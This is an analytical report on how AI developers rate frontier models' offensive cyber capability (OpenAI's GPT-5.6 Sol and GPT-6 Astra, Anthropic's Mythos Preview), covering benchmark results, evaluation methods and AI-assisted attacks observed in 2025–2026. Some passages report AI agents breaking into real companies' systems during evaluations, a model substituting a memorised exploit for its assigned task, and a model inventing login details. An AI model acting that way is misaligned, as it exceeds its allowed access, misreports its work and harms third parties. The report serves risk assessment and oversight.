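A company usually starts by working out how attackers might misuse a model and which steps would normally hold them back. It then tests the model on those steps, often once without safeguards, once with them, and again close to release. The Forum lists five abilities as strong signs that a model may have crossed a threshold: planning attacks, finding new zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining wider access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without help. For each ability, the company should ask whether the model does significantly better than other available resources. There is no agreement on how many of these signs are enough to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold.

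In biology, OpenAI uses approximate pass marks, often the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High level in biology and chemistry. On one of them, with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%, largely because it refused many questions. OpenAI took the cautious approach of counting those refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. Astra finished above the pass mark on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. The scoring rule can therefore determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

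OpenAI once used a pass mark of 30% on a test of predicting which proteins bind to each other as a threshold for a higher biology level. It reasoned that errors compound over the steps of a project, so a real change in ability is most likely when success at each step is already fairly high. This is the same argument as the chain formula in the theory section.

For its Critical cyber threshold, OpenAI looks for a complete working exploit against hardened software that people use, and it sets no comparable pass mark.

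### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. By the time it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, its main test for that level was no longer useful. OpenAI had chosen the test's 63 hacking puzzles because GPT-5.3-Codex rarely solved them, and OpenAI reports that Sol scored 96.7%.

To check whether Sol had reached the Critical level, OpenAI had it search widely used, hardened software for flaws over several days. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained limited control of the program. It got further with one flaw than GPT-5.5 had, but never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI concluded that the main bottleneck was judgement. Sol could search broadly, but it was worse at deciding which leads to pursue further and at turning a crash into control of the program.

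Sol had improved considerably on other tests but stayed in the same category. AISI found that it completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 in the same comparison. Sol also scored 95% on AISI's expert tasks, up from 85%. Irregular found Sol equal to GPT-5.5 or slightly stronger. The rise of 50 percentage points on The Last Ones did not change the rating because the range had weak defences and the Critical threshold is about hardened targets.

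The High category is also very broad. OpenAI gave that rating both to GPT-5.3-Codex, which completed none of Irregular's long CyScenarioBench operations, and to Sol, which succeeded in a little over a quarter of its attempts.

### What tipped the judgement on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted the use of Astra before it had firmly concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it could no longer rule out that level. It paused internal work with the model unless that work met stricter security rules, and it began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the threshold, and it published the system card two days later, when the release began.

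The most important new evidence came from tests that OpenAI's own security experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a target, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, and told it what to achieve. The experts could step in for safety and to confirm results, but not to suggest ideas or steer the research.

Astra found several unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined flaws into a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra built a working exploit within 12 hours.

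Sol had never produced a complete exploit, so this looks like a discrete change. But OpenAI tested the two models differently. It retired the flaw-hunting test it had used on Sol and relied instead on automated benchmarks and expert-led tests, and the system card gives no result for Sol on the new expert tests. Some of the apparent jump could come from the new set-up. Running Sol on the same browser and operating system, with the same helper agents and the same amount of time, would show how much.

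OpenAI's two accounts of the operating system result also differ on whether Astra combined flaws. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Astra combined several, but wrote in the system card that Astra found several and needed only one for the finished exploit. The browser result is therefore better evidence that Astra could combine flaws.

Whether these results meet the definition depends on how strictly one reads it. The threshold requires exploits for "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes two successes. It also rules out human intervention, but the experts noticed the missing browser protections and set the second task. OpenAI's plain-language summary is looser, requiring that nobody guide each step. Irregular's tests for OpenAI included no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

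The rating is still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the best-protected programs in wide use, and a model that can break both in a few days is likely to succeed against other software. The other condition, novel attacks on hardened targets, gained outside support three months later, when both Astra models solved Zero Energy in AISI's tests (*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

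### The two models side by side

The table lists the published results on cyber ability for both models, with gains in percentage points. Most of OpenAI's figures come from its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the rest come from the two system cards and AISI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's tests** | | | |
| ExploitBench, partial credit | 78.5% | 100% | +21.5 |
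| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% (11.5% with fewer limits) | 39.0% | +33.5 (+27.5) |
| ExploitGym, complete exploits only | 30.3% | 42.4% | +12.1 |
| SEC-Bench Pro, finding flaws | 79.1% | 85.4% | +6.3 |
| SRE-Bench, reverse engineering, one attempt | 55.9% | 88.0% | +32.1 |
| SRE-Bench, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | +30.5 |
| Sandbox Bench | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | +40.9 |
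| **Irregular's tests** | | | |
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | +23.0 |
| FrontierCyber, hardest level | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% | +32 |
| CyScenarioBench, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | +30 |
| Atomic tasks, solved at least once | 22 of 22 | 20 of 22 | −9 |
| Atomic tasks, finding and exploiting flaws | 91% | 100% | +9 |
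| Atomic tasks, network attacks | 98% | 100% | +2 |
| Atomic tasks, evasion | 56% | 52% | −4 |
| **AISI's test** | | | |
| Zero Energy | None solved | 11 of 11 completed runs | +100 |

The step from High to Critical looks small on some tests and large on others. On SEC-Bench Pro, which has 183 tasks, a six-point gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11 if the runs were independent). On Sandbox Bench, the difference between 1 success and 10 is much less likely to be chance (p ≈ 0.004). Sol had already scored 96.7% on the old puzzle set, so that test could have shown a gain of at most 3.3 points, and an evaluator using it alone would have seen almost no difference between a High model and a Critical one.

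But Astra was much more skilled than Sol overall, so it is not an example of a slightly better model crossing an important threshold. It scored at least 20 points higher on most tests where Sol had plenty of room to improve. The tests on which the gain looks small were mostly ones where Sol already scored close to the maximum.

ExploitGym is the main exception, since neither model came close to the maximum score. It gives no partial credit, so Astra's 12-point gain means it built complete exploits for about 105 more of the 869 flaws. That is a solid gain, but on its own it would not explain why the two models should be in different risk categories.

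Changes in how a benchmark is scored or run can shift a model's result by as much as the difference between Sol and Astra. According to Penligent, a security vendor, Sol scored 73.5% on ExploitBench, 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro and 33.7% on ExploitGym at its launch. OpenAI then changed how it scored or ran all three, and Sol's results moved to 78.5%, 79.1% and 30.3%. On SEC-Bench Pro, Sol's gain from the changes was larger than Astra's lead over it. Irregular's FrontierCyber results for Sol also changed, from 19 of 197 challenges in Sol's system card to 34 of 226 in Astra's. Comparing the scores from each model's own launch would therefore give the wrong gains, sometimes by a wide margin.

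OpenAI also suspects that the perfect ExploitBench score is too high, because Astra may have seen old flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different past flaw from memory instead. OpenAI therefore built the newer version of the test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Both models scored much lower on it. OpenAI acknowledges that a 300-turn limit held Sol back, and Sol's score doubled to 11.5% with fewer limits. Astra still has a large lead on the newer test, but OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit fully, so the highest possible score is unknown.

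Evasion, or avoiding detection, is the only skill in the table that did not improve. Its score fell from 56% to 52%, a drop that is probably too small to mean anything. Stealth is not part of OpenAI's definition of Critical, so a model can reach that top category without being good at evasion. A well-monitored company might therefore face a smaller increase in danger than the change of category suggests.

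### After the top level

Critical is OpenAI's highest cyber rating, so improvements beyond that level can't trigger a new one. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy almost three times faster than GPT-6 Astra and much more cheaply, but it has the same rating. Irregular estimated that each success with GPT-6 Astra cost about a third as much as with Sol. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't include price, so savings like these can't affect the rating.

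OpenAI also dropped its two tests for the High cyber level when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, because models had saturated them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on tests that inform the Critical cyber assessment and another on additional tests, but none on tests for High. For biology, it still has sections for both levels. Its headings also describe the biology tests as used "to assess" a level and the cyber tests as ones that "inform the assessment". This difference in wording may not be deliberate, but it matches OpenAI's decision on Astra, in which experts' judgement counted for more than any score.

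### Mythos Preview: a different decision on similar scores

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026. OpenAI later released Sol widely, with safeguards, and rated it below Critical. But the two models had very similar results on public tests. Penligent lists ExploitBench scores of 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 73.5% for Sol. On The Last Ones, the first version of Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, a later version finished 6 of 10, and Sol finished 7 of 10.

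A difference of less than one point on ExploitBench can't explain such different decisions. Timing may partly explain them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no other model had finished The Last Ones, and software makers had not had time to use a model that strong to find flaws in their own software. By the time Sol came out, several models had similar abilities. The same score can justify stronger restrictions on the first model to reach it than on the third, because withholding the third denies attackers less.

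Anthropic's formal definition, shown in the table of company thresholds, includes finding new zero-day exploit chains as an example of the dangerous ability and contains no score. A model that builds such chains for real software would fit this description fairly well. However, a company can restrict access to a model as a precaution without declaring that the model has crossed a threshold.

For both OpenAI and Anthropic, the strongest public evidence is a few complete exploits in real products. OpenAI's come from expert tests, and Anthropic's 2026 account describes five multi-step exploits against widely used software. Neither company reports how often its model failed at similar tasks, so these results are of little use for comparing the two models.

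Both companies now control who may use which abilities, as well as whether a model is released. OpenAI describes Anthropic's Mythos as the same model as Claude Fable, but with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak Blue, gives approved defenders a less restricted version of Astra. With arrangements like these, a company no longer has to withhold a whole model because it crossed a threshold, so the company gives up less by admitting the crossing.

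### Who checks the company?

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, chose the tests, supervised the experts and made the final decision. It says that an internal advisory group advised that Astra's safeguards were sufficient and that the company's leadership agreed. OpenAI did not name the products that Astra broke into. This is sensible while some systems remain unpatched, but it prevents outsiders from checking how well protected those products were.

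Outside testing reduces this problem but doesn't solve it. Irregular tested Astra before release and found that it solved two and a half times as many FrontierCyber challenges as Sol, with successes against browsers, phones and cloud databases. This supports OpenAI's claim of a large improvement, but Astra's failures on fully hardened targets mean it doesn't support every part of the Critical definition. AISI gave clearer support, but only after the release. Neither organisation could decide the rating.

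A rating of High would have let OpenAI launch Astra sooner and with fewer restrictions, which arguably makes the rating it chose more credible. But strong hacking results also impress customers, and the launch post lists Astra's perfect ExploitBench score among its achievements. Outside checks are most needed when a company decides that a model has not crossed a threshold, because a mistake in that direction saves the company money.

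A decision that a model has not crossed a threshold is harder to support with evidence, because even repeated failures leave some doubt. A model with a one-in-five chance of breaking each hardened target would fail on all five targets in a test about a third of the time. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more capability. The conclusion that Sol was not Critical was therefore weaker than the conclusion that Astra was.

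Replacing expert judgement with a fixed score would create other disputes. Suppose a company set a pass mark of 40% on a test with 20 flaws and gave a model one attempt at each. A model with a true success rate of 30% would reach the mark about 23% of the time, while one with a true rate of 50% would miss it about 13% of the time. Using more tasks would reduce the role of luck, but a change in scoring method could still move a model across the mark. One such change moved Sol's score by several points. Companies would also have a reason to choose favourable settings.

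Margins make such disputes less important by moving the difficult decision to an earlier point, where a mistake usually does less harm. The Forum notes that several frameworks have lower tiers that trigger precautions well before risk becomes intolerable. OpenAI's statement in August worked similarly. The company needed only to conclude that it couldn't rule out Critical, which takes much less evidence than showing that a model has crossed that threshold.

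### Acting too early or too late

How cautious a company should be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *q* be the probability that a model has crossed the line, *E* the cost of adding safeguards it doesn't need, and *L* the cost of leaving out safeguards it does need. Acting is the better choice when

q > E / (E + L)

If a late response does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary one, the company should act once it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. If it does 99 times as much harm, a 1% chance is enough. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but when a late response would be much worse than an unnecessary one, "we can't rule it out" can be a good reason to act.

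Some of the harm from acting too early falls on defenders. OpenAI tested how often Astra completed requests for a working demonstration of a flaw, which defenders use to judge whether the flaw is dangerous and how urgently to fix it. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised practice attacks, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A company that applied the standard safeguards to a model too weak to need them would deprive most defenders of this help while protecting very few victims.

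Safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected its monitoring to pause or stop some tasks by mistake, including long tasks that have little to do with security. The company has also delayed its own training. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer.

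That incident also shows the harm that can come from acting too late. It was serious even though Astra was not involved and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical, the top level. Restrictions on customers would have made no difference, because the agents were working inside OpenAI's own testing programme. OpenAI now applies its stricter controls to Astra during development as well as after release.

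A late decision does harm for longer if the model's weights have been published, because the developer can't take them back. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards after discovering a mistake, although it can't undo earlier attacks. In the formula, *L* is therefore much larger for an open-weight release, so the developer should act on a much smaller chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

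## What has been observed in real attacks

Until late 2026, most public evidence about AI in real attacks came from single cases. Britain's NCSC then reported a general rise, which it attributed to attackers exploiting old weaknesses faster and more cheaply, not to any ability that typical attackers had previously lacked.

### An espionage campaign run mostly by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to spy on about thirty organisations, and had got into a small number of them. According to Anthropic, the model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign. *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, an article by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes how the model mapped the targets' systems, exploited flaws, spread through networks and analysed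 the intelligence it found. The model also made things up, sometimes reporting login details that didn't work or presenting public information as secret.

Some outside experts were unconvinced. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without evidence others could verify. Security companies usually publish technical traces of an attack so that other organisations can check their own networks, and critics complained that Anthropic had not done so. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, another security company, doubted that attackers could get so much useful work out of models that often gave everyone else refusals or misleading answers.

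Tentler's doubt is somewhat weaker now that newer models have completed whole simulated attacks. Zugec's objection is harder to answer, because Anthropic held the conversation records, the victims held the evidence of what had happened on their networks, and outsiders could not compare the two.

Even if Anthropic's figures are right, the model may have been far from able to run a campaign alone. Under the chain formula, a model with a 90% success rate per step completes a 32-step attack 3.4% of the time. If people check its progress at five points, they divide the attack into six stretches of a little over five steps, and they can have the model repeat any stretch that went wrong. The model completes a stretch 57% of the time, so each stretch takes fewer than two tries on average. The attack will then usually succeed with people doing a small share of the work, provided the repeated tries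 don't alert the target.

The figures are better evidence of increased throughput. If people did only 10% to 20% of the work and labour was the limiting factor, the same team could run five to ten times as many campaigns.

### Models that entered real companies' systems

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks and defence within months. The agencies had already observed AI making intrusions more efficient, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary of the warning by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

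Several break-ins that summer involved no criminals. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means. Google said its model Gemini had breached three companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

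These incidents partly answer the objection that evaluators plant weaknesses in their simulated networks, because some real companies evidently have weaknesses that a model can exploit with ordinary skill. But the incidents don't show how common such companies are. There is no count of the real systems that models tried and failed to enter, so the share of attempts that succeed is unknown.

The incidents are also poor evidence of how much human attackers gain from AI. A competent person might have entered the same systems by the same basic means, but nobody tested this. An AI company's tests can also involve more agents than a small criminal group would pay for. About 700 agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR.

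A model that uses basic methods in an attack may still have advanced skills. Some of the models involved were among the strongest in the world, and an attacker with advanced skills has no reason to use them when there is an easier way in.

### Record patching without a matching rise in attacks

After the Five Eyes warning, software makers issued patches at record rates. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovered many hidden flaws in quick succession. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said major suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed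 more than a thousand in a month.

Yet by late September attacks had not risen comparably. Slow adoption by attackers and an advantage for defenders are possible reasons, but ordinary criminals may also never have been short of flaws to exploit. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 still used familiar methods, such as exploiting known flaws in internet-facing systems. Even state-linked hackers often exploited flaws that already had a patch. A criminal group that already knows of more flaws than it has time to exploit will benefit from an agent that exploits them, but not from learning of another thousand.

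### The "marked rise" since September

On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, linked the rise to ready-made agent software built for security teams that attack organisations with their permission. Attackers had begun to use it against organisations that had not given permission, running it on cheap open models or on commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

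*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI agents tried one internet-facing service after another in quick succession. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue.

The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses was new and that the agents' tools provided only what a typical attacker could already get. It still called the result "an uplift in capability". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) lists the NCSC's reasons: compared with people working without the software, agents are faster, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale.

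Thoroughness alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a company has 200 services exposed to the internet, and three have a weakness that any competent attacker would recognise. A person with time to check 20 services at random has about a 27% chance of finding at least one of the three. An agent that checks all 200 will always find at least one, even if it is no better at recognising weaknesses.

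Speed can matter as much. Suppose a company installs a fix after seven days. It is exposed for two days if attackers begin to exploit the flaw after five days, and for six if they begin after one.

Three weeks before the NCSC's announcement, officials said they had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws. Both statements could be true, since they may concern different quantities. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 attacks involved AI in the summer, and that attackers then added 40 more AI-assisted attacks. AI-assisted attacks would have risen fivefold, while the total would have risen by only 4%. If attackers had instead switched from manual methods to agents without launching more attacks, the total wouldn't have changed.

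The agency's yearly statistics can't settle the question because they end on 31 August 2026, just before the reported rise. Constantin reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in that year, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant. At that rate, about 20 nationally significant incidents would occur in three months. If incidents were independent, a three-month count of 30 or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the count would have to rise by about half to stand out clearly. If the underlying rate rose by a quarter, the count would reach 30 only about 18% of the time. Real counts fluctuate more than this because many attackers may exploit the same flaw at once.

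### A fall in cost or a new skill?

The NCSC's explanation fits the cost model, in which familiar attacks increase once they become cheap enough to be profitable, better than a model in which attackers are limited mainly by lack of skill.

| | If attacks became cheaper | If AI passed a skill gate | What the NCSC reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses exploited | Familiar ones | Some that few attackers could exploit before | None that were new |
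| Victims | Mostly poorly protected | Some well protected | Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of it |
| What changed before the rise | Prices or access | The ability of the models | Cheap open models, illegal resellers and ready-made software |

The last row is the least decisive, because cheap models were also becoming more capable. The open-weight GLM-5.2 came out in June and GLM-5.3 in August. If open models passed a capability threshold over the summer that the leading models had passed in April, we would see much the same rise in attacks from September. The ready-made software also spread around then, so the date alone can't separate these causes.

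The comparison with a "typical" attacker also leaves out beginners, who may gain more than speed from an agent. Martin reports an FBI warning that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the software that was getting the most attention at the time. Those groups presumably differ widely in skill, so the same software could have reduced the work for some users and made attacks possible for others.

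A small gain in skill can lower the cost of an attack. In a hypothetical example, an agent spends $5 on each target but gets stuck so often that a person must watch it for an hour, which costs another $50. A slightly better model that recovers from its own failures can run unattended, so the cost per target falls from $55 to $5. An attack worth $20 on average would then become profitable. The new model could still use the same techniques against the same weaknesses. Persistence on long tasks could therefore have caused the rise, even if investigators who saw only the attacks found no sign of a new hacking skill.

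Investigators who recovered attackers' software could test this by running it with older and newer models on copies of the same weakly protected systems and measuring how often a person had to step in. If the older models did nearly as well, the spread of the software or cheaper access would be the better explanation. If the older models kept getting stuck, the improvement in the models probably mattered.

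For now, cost is a better explanation than a skill threshold for the type of attack the NCSC saw. The evidence about why attacks became cheaper is weaker, and it doesn't rule out a modest improvement in the models' reliability.

### Canada's breach and the NCSC's call for a response

The following week, Associated Press' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reported unauthorised activity in Canadian government networks that apparently involved AI tools. According to Bot Mutiny's *Canada Says Suspected AI-Enabled Cyberattack Hit Government Networks* (2026), the foreign ministry had found a breach of its online system for export permits on 25 November, after several weeks of suspicious activity across government. Much like the NCSC, Canada's cyber security centre said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities were well known, but that AI helped attackers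 find and use them more quickly, which left organisations less time to respond.

Prime Minister Mark Carney said that the attack on Canadian government networks had compromised some data, according to Bureau of AI's *Canadian government networks hit by AI-enabled cyberattack that compromised data* (2026), but officials did not name an attacker or say which data was affected. Slashdot's *Canada Joins UK, European Commission In Reporting AI-Assisted Cyberattack* (2026) points to similar disclosures elsewhere in the preceding weeks. The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) describes a wave of attacks. There has certainly been a wave of disclosures, but agencies that have just learned what AI-assisted attacks look like will also recognise more of them.

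Government networks differ from small victims that become profitable to attack when costs fall, because a spy may value an export permit system for reasons unrelated to money. But a large government has many websites and services, and an exhaustive search that takes little effort is most useful against an organisation that can't watch all of them closely.

In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on 1 December, Britain's NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk. The immediate reason was that two OpenAI models had succeeded in a test on AISI's Zero Energy range, not a new incident. The December warning therefore concerned attacks on better-protected networks, while the November warning concerned basic weaknesses that attackers were already exploiting. As Zorz notes, AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

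KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date. The NCSC wants organisations to remove systems from the internet if they don't need to be there, patch the rest within hours instead of days, and replace old systems that they can't patch or monitor. These measures work against low-effort attacks as well as skilled ones. In the earlier example, attackers need a day, so a company that patches within hours is no longer exposed by then.

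The agency expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027. This forecast is cautious, because AISI estimates that open models are four to six months behind the leaders. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so if the lag held, an open model would match it between January and March 2027. An open model would then match the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, between March and May.

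In its annual review, the NCSC also rates it "highly likely" that by 2028 attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure, and that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations. British intelligence analysts use "highly likely" to mean a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports Horne's warning, in a speech earlier in 2026, that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale.

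These projections are stated confidently, but they don't give the expected number of attacks. A single ransomware attack would fulfil the infrastructure projection, whether total harm had doubled or hardly changed. The projections also don't specify whether any increase would be gradual or sudden. According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

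Martin reports that the government has also allocated £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the economy, and £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, the NCSC's planned national defence system. If these projects make attacks harder or more expensive, some forecasts could turn out wrong because the warnings led to better defences.

### The limits of incident data

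Recorded cases probably make attackers' use of AI look cruder than it is, because agencies can study only the attacks that somebody detects, and skilled users are probably better at staying quiet. If half of all AI-assisted attacks were noisy and half were quiet, and defenders detected 80% of the noisy ones but only 10% of the quiet ones, 89% of the detected attacks would be noisy. The NCSC found the new agent software noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be built for stealth.

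Investigators who detect an attack may not be able to tell whether AI was involved. Speed and repetition suggest an AI agent, but criminals used automated tools long before language models. AI companies can see how their models are used but usually not what happened to the victims, who see only the intrusion. Open models make this harder because their developers have no records of how attackers use them. If criminals move from Claude to an open model, Anthropic will see fewer attacks even if the total is rising.

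Identifying the attacker is a separate problem. An incident with no known culprit is weak evidence about which kinds of attacker benefit from AI.

Public evidence of a model's misuse also appears some time after the model's release. Attackers have to get access to the model, build or obtain software for it and choose targets, and then victims have to notice the attack. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and reported it two months later. The lack of a rise in attacks by September 2026 was therefore weak evidence about models released that summer. The attacks reported in November may have relied more on models from the spring or summer than on the strongest ones available by then.

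Counting attacks is also an unreliable way to measure harm. According to Constantin, the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of one attack in 2025 at about £196 million, or about 1.3% of the estimated £14.7 billion that malicious cyber activity costs British organisations each year. A thousand extra attacks on small websites could cost less than one more attack of that size.

The hardest problem is that real attacks, unlike RAND's trial, have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many of the attackers of autumn 2026 would have attacked the same victims without AI, and how many would never have started. A rise in AI-assisted attacks could therefore mean that AI caused more attacks, or that existing attackers started using AI.

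Comparing types of crime over time would help show whether AI agents are responsible. If they are, attacks on internet-facing systems should have risen since September relative to crimes for which the agents are of little use. Decoy systems that stay the same from month to month would also help, because they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. A jump in attempts at a steady success rate would suggest that attacks had become cheaper, while a higher success rate would suggest that attackers had become more capable.
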